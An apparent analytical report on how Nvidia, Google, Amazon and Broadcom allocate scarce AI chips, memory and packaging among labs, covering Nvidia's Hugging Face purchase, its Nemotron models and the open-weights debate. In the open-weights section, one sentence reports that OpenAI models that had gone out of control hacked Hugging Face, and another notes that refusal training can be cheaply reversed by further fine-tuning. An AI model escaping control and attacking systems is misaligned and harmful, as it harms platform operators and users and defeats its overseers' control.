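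Nvidia faces a serious allegation that it punishes disloyalty. In early 2024 Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the rival chipmaker Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that some of Nvidia's data center customers were afraid even to meet its competitors, in case Nvidia delayed chips they had already ordered. TechPowerUp reports that Scott Herkelman, a former AMD executive, agreed and said Nvidia treated resellers and the press similarly. Windows Central contrasts these claims with Huang's statement that Nvidia allocates chips fairly.

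Both men had competed with Nvidia, and neither was a data center customer. Ross was describing other people's fears, and customers can fear a punishment that Nvidia has never carried out. During a real shortage, a customer whose order arrives late cannot easily tell whether Nvidia is punishing it or is short of memory. That uncertainty could discourage customers from testing other chips even if Nvidia always follows its queue.

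Nvidia later licensed Groq's technology on a non-exclusive basis, and Ross, the best-known accuser, joined Nvidia, where he now works. Nvidia's cash flow statement for the six months to July 2026 lists $2.9 billion of payments to Groq. The agreement neither confirms nor disproves what Ross said in 2024.

### Who received the first Vera Rubin systems

Outsiders can rarely see who gets chips first, but new generations are an exception because Nvidia and its customers like to announce early deliveries. Oracle and CoreWeave were among the first to receive Vera Rubin racks for testing in June 2026, according to *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 stigao u Oracle i CoreWeave* (2026), a Serbian news item that draws on an Oracle executive's photographs. *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported deliveries to leading cloud providers that same month.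 *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle by late July.

Labs were also among the early recipients of one part of the system, the Vera processor. This general-purpose processor works alongside the Rubin GPU, and Nvidia also sells it separately. 郑 (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*, that Nvidia delivered Vera processors to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in June. Nvidia owns shares in all three. 郑 also describes Mistral, another lab Nvidia has invested in, as installing several thousand Rubin GPUs.

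These deliveries are hard to reconcile with a simple policy of punishing customers who use other chips. Google makes the TPU, the largest competitor to Nvidia's chips by computing power, yet its cloud was among the first four to have racks. Anthropic trains on TPUs and Trainium, and OpenAI buys from AMD. But Nvidia can hardly risk upsetting these customers, so their treatment is weak evidence of how it would treat a small cloud that ordered from a rival.

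The list of early customers also fits several allocation rules equally well. CoreWeave, in which Nvidia owns about 10%, was near the front, but so were three large companies with long experience of opening data centers quickly. A supplier that served ready customers first would also have chosen those three. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous generation.

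A customer that receives the first racks may also have to wait for larger shipments. Nvidia says volume shipments began in its third quarter, which ran from late July to October, and Shilov puts Vera Rubin's sales in that quarter at $20 billion. At Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, that is about half a gigawatt worldwide. Those sales were less than a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, so most customers were still receiving older chips. According to Patrizio (2026), in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, CoreWeave began offering Vera Rubin to its cloud customers around 1 October. That was more than three months after it received racks for testing.

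Nvidia also divides its engineers' scarce time among AI labs. Huang told Patel that the number of engineers assigned to the labs was "insane", and that their work often makes a lab's model run 50% faster and sometimes two or three times faster. If he is right, a lab with this help could sometimes get as much from 50,000 GPUs as a lab without it gets from 100,000. He described no queue for the engineers, so Nvidia may find it easier to favour a lab with their time than with early delivery of chips.

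### How Nvidia reserves memory and factories

Nvidia also faces shortages as a buyer, and it has responded by ordering years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and Shilov reports that they reached $390 billion in October. Nvidia says the July total is mainly for memory and manufacturing facilities. *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달"* (정, 2026), a Korean news report, attributes it chiefly to long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

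Nvidia's products cost it $24.1 billion in the July quarter, so $279 billion would pay for nearly three years of production at that rate. Even specialists underestimated the increase. In April, when the published figure was close to $100 billion, Patel cited a SemiAnalysis report that it would reach $250 billion, and it passed that level within months. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that the supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

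Orders like these can pay for factories that no one would otherwise build. Memory makers have often expanded during a boom and then watched prices collapse. Suppose a production line costs $10 billion and lasts four years. It earns $4 billion a year if the shortage continues and $1 billion a year in a glut, and the two are equally likely:

50% × $16 billion + 50% × $4 billion = $10 billion

On average, the owner of a new memory line only gets its money back, so it has no reason to build. If Nvidia promises to buy enough memory to earn the owner $3 billion a year after costs, the owner receives $12 billion in total whether or not there is a glut, so it builds the line. Nvidia then bears the loss if there is a glut, but it gets memory that would not otherwise have existed.

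Nvidia's November agreement with Kinsus, a Taiwanese company that makes the boards under the chips, shows that such expansion can be slow and tied to one customer. Kinsus plans to increase the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, but Kinsus does not expect the additional capacity until the third quarter of 2028.

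Whether these orders leave competitors short depends on how quickly suppliers can expand. Suppose memory makers produce 100 units, of which Nvidia takes 60 and everyone else takes 40. Nvidia then contracts for another 50. If the memory makers add 50 units in time, the others still get 40. If they can add only 30, Nvidia takes 110 of the 130 units and the others share 20. The contract therefore expands the industry in the long run but may leave Nvidia's rivals short of memory until the new factories open.

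Patel asked Huang whether locking up scarce parts was Nvidia's main protection against competitors. Huang said it was one of the things Nvidia could do that others would find hard. He added that many suppliers had expanded without a formal commitment because he had persuaded their chief executives that the demand would come. A start-up with a better accelerator could make the same argument to a memory maker, but it could not point to customers as evidence of that demand.

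Nvidia's orders for memory and manufacturing have not so far stopped its largest competitor, Google's TPUs, from growing. TPU shipments, measured by computing power, recently doubled, which required a great deal of both. Google and Broadcom can place very large orders of their own. AMD and younger chipmakers have less influence with suppliers, so a shortage would probably hurt them first.

### How TSMC and the memory makers divide their output

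TSMC has to divide scarce capacity among chip suppliers, much as Nvidia has to divide scarce chips among cloud companies, and it doesn't publish how much each supplier receives. In mid-2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that Nvidia would take about 60% of the world's wafers for TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2026, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. Google has no separate share in the forecast because most of its TPUs come through Broadcom. The forecast is old, and Broadcom's share may now be higher because TPU shipments have grown rapidly.

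Huang told Patel that Nvidia and TSMC have worked together for nearly 30 years without a legal contract, and that sometimes Nvidia gets the better deal and sometimes TSMC does, which he called "rough justice". This arrangement depends on each side expecting to need the other again, and it gives a long-standing customer an advantage that a newcomer can't buy. TSMC also has reason to support several customers, because if AMD or Broadcom weakened, Nvidia could press it for lower prices.

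AI chips have gained capacity partly by displacing other products. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI would use 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027. The same lines make Vera Rubin and processors for phones and computers. If total capacity did not change, that shift would allow AI chip output to grow by 43%. Taking the remaining 14% of capacity would add only another 16%. After 2027, most growth in AI chip output would have to come from new factories or from moving chips to newer processes.

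Huang doesn't expect this limit to last. He told Patel that no bottleneck in chipmaking lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. His example was advanced packaging, which had been the industry's worst shortage until suppliers doubled capacity repeatedly and people stopped talking about it. He worries more about the supply of electricity, plumbers and electricians. The example supports him, but packaging lines are easier to add than factories full of lithography machines. Even two or three years is a long time for a lab when Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year.

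Memory makers usually divide their output by selling it in advance. A maker of high-bandwidth memory has to test its stacks with each accelerator, then agree on volumes and prices before production begins. Micron announced in December 2025 that it had already agreed on volumes and prices for its entire 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory. A chip supplier that sees extra demand mid-year may therefore be able to get more processors from TSMC but not the memory to go with them. Nvidia's multi-year contracts force competitors to commit even earlier.

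### What it costs a lab to be one generation late

In July 2026 郑 reported that, in a test by CoreWeave, Vera Rubin processed ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation when running DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. At that rate, a lab with a fixed supply of electricity could do as much work in one month on the new racks as in ten months on the old ones. If it had to wait three months for the new racks, it would lose the equivalent of 27 months of old-rack output, the difference between the 30 months' worth it could have done and the three it did.

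Nvidia's published result of ten times the work per megawatt is close to a best case for the company. The test covers inference on one model, and most labs will gain less on training and on their own software. Nvidia also estimates that its sales per gigawatt have risen from $25 billion to $40 billion, so the gain per dollar spent with Nvidia is smaller, at about six times the work.

A more modest gain still matters in training. Suppose a run takes 90 days on old chips and 30 on new ones. A lab that starts at once on old chips finishes on the same day as a lab that waits 60 days for new ones. A competitor that has the new chips from the start finishes 60 days before either, and could complete two more runs by the time the others finish their first.

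Delays also affect models that labs have already trained. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, it first limited the model to subscribers paying $200 a month. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company was out of GPUs and would add tens of thousands the following week. Subscribers on the $20 plan began getting access about a week after the release. OpenAI lacked chips in general, rather than a particular generation, and the week's delay did it little lasting harm.

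Repeated delays are a bigger problem for a lab than a single delay. Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new design, Feynman, in 2028. A lab that receives each one a year after its competitors is always a generation behind and has to compensate with more electricity, more old chips or more efficient models.

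## Nvidia's own models and its support for open-weight models

Nvidia also trains its own models and publishes many of them for anyone to download, although each one takes up chips and engineers' time. The free models are complements to its accelerators. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia wrote that demand for open models "promotes use of our products worldwide", but that demand for its own products could fall if developers mainly ran such models on competitors' platforms.

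A bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT leaves the choice of chips to the lab. If it downloads an open-weight model instead, it has to find accelerators itself or pay a hosting company that has them. Nvidia said in its results for the quarter to January 2026 that hosting companies such as Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI cut their costs by up to 90% when they ran open models on its Blackwell chips. That figure is a best case reported by the chips' seller, but even a much smaller saving would help these hosts charge less than a lab does.

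### Nemotron

Nvidia's main language models are called Nemotron. Nvidia introduced the Nemotron 3 generation in December 2025 and announced three sizes: Nano, with about 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), Super, with about 100 billion, and Ultra, with about 500 billion. The models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only about a tenth of the parameters process each word, so they need much less computation than their size suggests.

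Along with the parameters of its Nemotron models, Nvidia published about three trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one) and software for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Most companies that publish open-weight models keep their data private. A researcher who suspects that a Nemotron model has memorised the answers to a test can at least search the published part of the data. Nvidia's licence lets companies change the models and use them commercially.

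Nvidia trains its larger Nemotron models partly in NVFP4, a four-bit number format designed for its hardware, which Blackwell chips can process directly. Storing 500 billion parameters takes about 250 gigabytes of memory at four bits each, compared with 1,000 at 16 bits, so a model of that size fits on fewer chips. Nvidia doesn't require users to run Nemotron on its chips, but a chip that lacks the format has to convert the numbers first and loses some of the benefit, so the free model works best on Nvidia's hardware.

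Nvidia also publishes Cosmos, a family of models that simulate the physical world, and GR00T, which controls humanoid robots.

Japanese companies and research institutions are building models for particular industries on Nemotron, according to Nvidia's results for the July quarter. In the quarter to April, Nvidia launched the Nemotron Coalition, a group of AI companies that help develop open models. Its members include Mistral, in which Nvidia owns shares.

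Nemotron is weaker than the best open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese labs have released open models that rival leading American ones on benchmarks at much lower cost, citing Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an example. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, a later Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight models in early December 2026 on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were stronger still.

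### What Nvidia spends on its models

In July 2026 Nvidia had $29 billion of contracts to rent cloud computing for research on its open models and its self-driving software. It does not publish how much goes to each. The payments peak at $8 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would need about $10.7 billion of extra chip sales to recover that $8 billion. This is 2.3% of its annual revenue at the October pace. Including salaries would raise the figure, but the computing probably costs Nvidia less than it appears to, because part of the rent pays for chips that Nvidia sold to the cloud companies at a profit.

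As with Nvidia's investments in labs, most of the extra sales should come after the shortage ends. Until then, Nvidia's researchers are using computing power that a lab could have rented.

### The purchase of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, founded in 2016, runs the main website where developers share open models. Jensen Huang writes in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that it has more than 18 million users, who have shared over 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. Nvidia has contributed more than 500 of the models and describes itself as the largest contributor.

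On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for exactly $12,930,300,000. The first six digits, 129303, are the Unicode number of the hugging-face emoji, so someone evidently chose the exact figure as a joke. About $11.9 billion is cash for shareholders, and up to $1 billion is equity to retain employees, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an automated summary of Nvidia's filing.

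Hugging Face's own earnings cannot explain the $12.93 billion Nvidia is paying for it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, puts the price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of only about $150 million. The price equals about two weeks of Nvidia's gross profit. Morningstar's research note *Nvidia* calls the deal financially immaterial but useful for spreading open models, including Nvidia's Nemotron.

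According to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Bet*, Nvidia offered late in 2025 to invest $500 million in Hugging Face at a valuation of $7 billion, and Hugging Face reportedly refused because it did not want a dominant investor to sway its decisions. The investment would have bought about 7% of the company. Within a year, Hugging Face agreed to let Nvidia buy the whole company, and Huang wrote that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached him.

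### Promises of neutrality

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder and will keep supporting other companies' chips and clouds. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks corporate promises, lists four commitments, three of them from Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. The fourth, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing, comes from Huang.

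Hugging Face could keep these promises and still favour Nvidia. It could continue to support AMD's chips but make Nvidia's the default on every model's page, or prepare the Nvidia version of a new model on the first day and the AMD version a month later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the platform would not prioritise Nvidia's hardware over competing chips. This stricter promise would rule out both tactics, but competitors would find it hard to enforce because Nvidia made it to the public and not to them.

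Nvidia's commercial self-interest may better protect Hugging Face's neutrality. The investor Michael Monaghan told Axios that neutrality keeps developers on the platform (*Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, 2026). Morningstar likewise thinks model builders will stay unless Nvidia carelessly runs the platform in its own favour. Developers can publish the same files elsewhere, so obvious favouritism would damage what Nvidia had bought. Subtle favouritism is harder to notice, so it is less likely to drive developers away.

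Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that ownership would also let Nvidia see which models and datasets were gaining popularity weeks before the technology press did. Hugging Face already publishes download counts, so the advantage would come from finer detail, such as which companies download a model and what hardware they run it on. Nvidia could use this data, which none of the four promises covers, to tune its software early for model designs that are spreading.

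### The merger review

According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources. CNBC also found that an inquiry was under way, but it gave no details of what officials were asking, according to *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (EconoTimes, 2026).

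The inquiry runs alongside a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials have examined Nvidia's licence and hiring deal with the chipmaker Groq, a deal Stan values at $20 billion, to see whether it was structured to escape a merger review. According to 鲍's Chinese news report, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, they have also looked at Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software gets more work out of AI chips, and SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules jobs on supercomputers. After the SchedMD purchase, AI specialists worried about access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open, much as it has now done with Hugging Face. The experience of SchedMD's customers could therefore provide early evidence of how Nvidia treats such promises.

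Officials are also reportedly asking whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers that agreed to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, Nvidia used the shortage to win sales in markets where it has more competition. The investigation doesn't prove that it did, and Nvidia has long maintained that it allocates chips fairly.

The purchase had not closed by 4 December 2026. Nvidia still expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, and Delangue said the changes in Nvidia's leadership had not derailed it. Regulators could block the deal, clear it, or turn some of Nvidia's promises into binding conditions.

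### A rival to the labs or a check on them

The investor Jed Ellerbroek estimated for Axios that seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. He expects Nvidia to widen its customer base by commoditising the products that complement its chips, both AI models and cloud computing. Analysts told The Daily Upside that cheap open models could also leave the big labs with less money to design chips to replace Nvidia's.

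Whether this works depends on how much computing the open model uses and whose chips it runs on. Suppose a lab charges $10 for a batch of work, spends $4 of that on computing, and runs half its work on Nvidia's chips. A host offers a comparable open model for $5 per batch, also spends $4 on computing, and uses only Nvidia's chips. A smaller open model costs $2.50 per batch, of which $1.50 is computing. The table shows the results for a customer that starts with 100 batches from the lab.

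| Customer's choice | Customer pays | Spent on computing | Spent on Nvidia-based computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with the lab | $1,000 | $400 | $200 |
| Open model, same amount of work | $500 | $400 | $400 |
| Open model, same budget | $1,000 | $800 | $800 |
| Smaller open model, same amount of work | $250 | $150 | $150 |

In the second row, Nvidia gains even though total computing does not grow, because work moves away from Google's and Amazon's chips. In the last row, it loses because the customer has found a model that needs much less hardware. Nvidia therefore benefits most when open models are capable and heavily used, and when customers spend their savings on more AI.

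Nvidia's support for the labs gives it a reason not to promote open models. If open models reduced the value of its nearly $50 billion of investments in frontier labs by 10%, it would lose about $5 billion. Extra chip sales equal to 1.4% of a year's revenue would make up for that. Nvidia still has good reason to want cheaper models, but the Ohio guarantee is a larger concern than the investments because lower profits would make OpenAI more likely to miss its rent.

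So far Nvidia does more to hold down the labs' prices than to compete with them at the frontier. Morningstar expects companies to use open models for heavy, repetitive work and to pay more for closed ones, such as Claude, where mistakes are costly. Nvidia's Nemotron competes for the heavy, repetitive work, but even there, much of the pressure on prices comes from Chinese labs. According to EconoTimes, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B reached first place in Hugging Face's most-liked ranking in September.

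Nvidia may soon compete more directly with the labs that buy its chips. Stan reports that Nvidia is in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, an American maker of open models that it already backs. A company that owned Nemotron, Reflection and Hugging Face would build open models and control the main place where people find them. Labs would then have more reason to worry about what Nvidia learns from their chip orders.

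### Nvidia's safety commitments

Nvidia has to assess the risks of its own models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, published in early 2025, scores a model from 1 to 5 according to its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Models with high scores get a more detailed assessment of four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. If a model shows frontier capabilities before release, Nvidia plans to let only essential staff access its parameters.

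That last measure protects a model while Nvidia is testing it, but Nvidia often publishes its models' parameters, and anyone can then download them. The decision to release therefore matters more for Nvidia than for a lab that keeps its model on its own servers and can add restrictions later.

Nvidia releases each model with a model card, a document that describes the model and its limits. The cards include separate sheets on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. Many entries are short statements about intended uses and restrictions, which help a company decide whether a model suits its product. They are less useful for judging how much the model could help an attacker, because that requires results from tests with the safeguards removed.

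Nvidia has also agreed, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, to form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may have to start work before they know what standards to apply.

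Nvidia is the only one of the six companies that earns most of its money from selling chips, and the other five all use them. It affects AI far more through the accelerators it sells than through its own models. The reported commitments concern each company's own teams and controls. An auditor could find a flaw in Nemotron or in the way Nvidia approves releases, but the commitments do not oblige Nvidia to examine what a customer trains.

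### The dispute over open weights

Nvidia says that in July 2026 it and more than 200 other companies and organisations signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Fortune reports that the signatories, who include Delangue, want the US government to support these models rather than restrict them. Huang argues that open models let universities, start-ups and public institutions use advanced AI without training it from scratch, and that this keeps leadership in AI from being concentrated in a few companies.

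Open weights also let researchers study a model's internal workings, test it without the developer's permission and repeat one another's experiments on an identical copy. A hospital can run the model on its own machines without sending patients' records to the developer. If the developer shuts down or changes its prices, users still have the model they rely on.

The main objection to open weights is that nobody can undo a release. A lab that discovers its hosted model is helping people write malware can block the requests, close the accounts and change the model that same day. A developer of open weights can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one and remove its safeguards. Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and further training on a small set of examples can reverse much of that at little cost. Leaving dangerous material out of the original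 training data is harder to reverse, because the model never learned it, but this can make the model worse at legitimate work such as defending computer networks.

Supporters answer that one more release adds little danger when similar models are already public. This is a fairly strong defence of Nemotron, since anyone who wants to misuse an open model can already get a stronger Chinese one. It would be a poor defence of an open model that was the first to have some dangerous ability, and Nvidia is spending money to bring its models closer to the frontier.

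Keeping weights private does not prevent every disaster. Axios reports that OpenAI models that had gone out of control hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. But a company that controls a model can at least shut it down after an attack, whereas no one could recall every copy of an open-weight model.

If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will also decide what to do about dangerous models that other people upload. It could test popular uploads and remove the worst, and Huang has promised to improve safety and model evaluation on the platform. Removing a model would make it harder to find but wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. Nvidia would also have a stronger financial reason to oppose restrictions on open models while policing the largest collection of them. When it announced the deal, it warned investors that government limits on open-source models could harm the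 platform.

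## Google, Amazon and Huawei as makers of both chips and models

Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic and also sells its own Gemini models to many of the businesses that might otherwise choose Claude. Every TPU it supplies therefore earns money for its cloud division but strengthens a competitor of its model division. Nvidia has less to lose than Google because it earns so little from its own models that it loses almost nothing when a lab that buys its chips builds better ones. Amazon and Huawei also make both chips and models, but each has less reason than Google to fear competition from the labs it supplies.

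### Google and Anthropic

Google Cloud (2025) announced in October that Anthropic planned to use up to one million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the deal as Google reserving a large share of its future TPU capacity for an outside lab. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom ships a million TPUs in about four months, far less time than at the 2025 rate.

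The two companies enlarged the arrangement several times in the following year.

| Date | What Anthropic gets | Size |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | TPUs in Google's cloud | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 gigawatt in 2026 |
| Early April 2026 | Newer TPUs through Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts from 2027 |
| Late April 2026 | More capacity from Google, and an investment | 5 gigawatts, up to $40 billion |
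| October 2026 (disclosed) | TPU capacity for delivery in 2028 to 2031 | $125 billion to $150 billion |

The two April entries may overlap, so adding their gigawatts could count some capacity twice. Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026) gives the late April figures. Google paid only about $10 billion of the investment at first.

Parekh (2026), in *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*, adds up the commitments in Anthropic's filing that involve TPUs and gets roughly $400 billion, about half of all the computing Anthropic has agreed to buy. The total may be too high, because Anthropic does not disclose how much of its Google cloud contract pays for TPUs rather than other services.

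After Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, Google owned 13.4% of the company, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the offer price, the stake was worth about $147 billion, four and a half times the $33 billion Google had invested.

Google's stake in Anthropic gives it little formal power. Its shares carry no votes, and court documents reported by Data Center Dynamics in 2025 showed that Google had no board seats or observers and could own at most 15%. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, puts the current cap at 14.99% and adds that Google can waive it. A cap that Google can lift by itself does little to protect Anthropic and may mainly help Google avoid trouble with regulators.

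Google has rights to be consulted and to advise Anthropic on certain matters, according to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Full text decision* on their partnership. The authority also describes Google's supply of computing as non-exclusive, so Anthropic can buy chips elsewhere. In November 2024 it concluded that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. The US Justice Department had proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies but later dropped the idea.

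Google's commercial influence probably matters more than these rights. Many businesses buy Claude through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provided about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies can see the prices and terms of its marketplace sales. Google can also learn about a lab's plans from its chip orders, as any chip supplier can, but it could use that knowledge to help its own competing models.

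### Broadcom between the labs

Broadcom has agreed to design and supply future generations of Google's TPUs through 2031, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Anthropic gets 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity through Broadcom, according to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

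Broadcom lets Anthropic pay rent with notes, and it also indirectly supports Anthropic's borrowing. According to Cape Fear Advisors, a separate company bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Broadcom would therefore lose heavily if Anthropic failed.

Broadcom also works on OpenAI's accelerator, Jalapeño. In October 2025 the two companies agreed to install ten gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI by the end of 2029. Parekh reports that the first chips should start running before the end of 2026. Broadcom trains no models that compete with its clients', so it can serve Google, Anthropic and OpenAI without favouring a lab of its own, but it still has to divide scarce memory and packaging among them.

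### Selling TPUs to other companies

For years, companies that wanted TPUs had to rent them in Google's cloud. By July 2026, Google had begun selling them for customers' own sites, though it kept most for itself, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* identifies one buyer as Meta, which also trains its own models. Google also sells TPUs through a joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone. Chen (2026) reports in *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers* that Google has even approached AI clouds that Nvidia backs.

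Two larger customers followed in October. Oracle said it would rent out Google's eighth-generation TPUs from 2027, becoming the first major cloud outside Google to do so. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. It had rented some in 2025 but then said it had no plans to use them specifically. Parekh notes that OpenAI is now hiring an engineer to tune its frontier models for training and inference on TPUs, which suggests more than a small trial.

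Google's finances help explain why it sells chips that it could rent out. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and its free cash flow was negative. Selling a TPU brings in cash much sooner than renting it out, which takes years to earn back the chip's cost and requires Google to find the building and electricity. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud division, told investors that customers buy a whole system of hardware, networking and software. A buyer that switches from Nvidia's system to Google's may find Google's just as hard to leave.

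### Google's own lab comes first

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that frontier research at Google DeepMind has first claim on the company's computing capacity, even though this can limit the cloud division's sales in the short run, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026).

Giving DeepMind priority should hurt new customers more than those with contracts. Suppose Google has 100 units of capacity, DeepMind needs 40, customers with contracts are due 50, and new customers want 30. The new customers get the remaining 10. If DeepMind's needs rise to 50, new customers get nothing, while Anthropic and others with contracts still receive their 50.

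Selling chips also limits Google's control over them. When a customer's contract ends, Google could in principle reassign a TPU in its own data center to DeepMind, but it can't do that with a TPU in Meta's building or one that Anthropic leases from Broadcom for its own site.

### Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI

Amazon makes Trainium chips, trains the Nova models, and rents computing to both Anthropic and OpenAI. It began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and put in about $8 billion in installments, as Nolan reports. Anthropic became its most important Trainium customer.

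Amazon built Project Rainier, a group of connected data centers whose largest site is in Indiana, for Anthropic. The cluster had nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips when Amazon announced in October 2025 that it was running, and Amazon expected Anthropic to use more than a million by the end of that year. A cluster this large gave Amazon evidence it could show other customers that Trainium could support frontier work. It also gave Anthropic's engineers a reason to write software for a chip that few other labs used.

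Amazon's early loans to Anthropic can convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Shares sold for $83 at the flotation, so each dollar lent at the lower price became worth almost $40. Lichtenberg puts Amazon's holding at 14.6%, worth $161 billion, against about $18 billion invested. If all the remaining loans converted, Amazon would own 23.6%, but a 12% cap prevents this unless Amazon waives it. Amazon's holding already looks higher than the cap, so the contract presumably counts shares differently.

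Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner reports that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches agreed amounts of computing capacity. Amazon's funding therefore increases as Anthropic uses more of its cloud.

Amazon's dealings with OpenAI began in November 2025, when OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract, mainly for Nvidia GPUs in Amazon's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, with $15 billion due at once and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI added $100 billion to its cloud contract over eight years and agreed to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion, which is consistent with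 these figures.

Amazon is therefore more a shareholder in two rival frontier labs than a competitor of such labs. If it pays the full $50 billion, it will own roughly 6% of OpenAI. For each dollar of value that moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would then gain 14.6 cents on its Anthropic stake and lose about 6 cents on its OpenAI stake. Its shares alone would give it a mild reason to serve Anthropic first in a shortage.

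### When refusing a rival would pay

Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier harms a rival by refusing to sell it something it needs, delivering it late or overcharging for it. A supplier that refuses to sell chips to a rival lab gives up the profit on those chips, and if it owns part of the lab, that stake also loses value. It gains only if its own models win enough extra business to outweigh these losses.

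Let R be the rival's spending on the supplier's chips and m the margin on them. Let k be the fraction of the rival that the supplier owns, L the fall in the rival's total value, and W the extra profit that the supplier's models win, all over the same period. Refusal pays if:

W > m × R + k × L

Suppose a rival spends $10 billion on a supplier's computing, the supplier's margin is 50%, and the supplier owns no stake in the rival. By refusing to sell, the supplier gives up $5 billion in profit, so its models must earn more than that in extra profit for refusal to be worthwhile. The extra profit depends on whether the rival can switch to other chips. If the supplier's models would gain $8 billion when the rival lost all of this computing, but the rival can replace 60% of it, the gain falls to about $3.2 billion. Refusal would then leave the supplier about $1.8 billion worse off.

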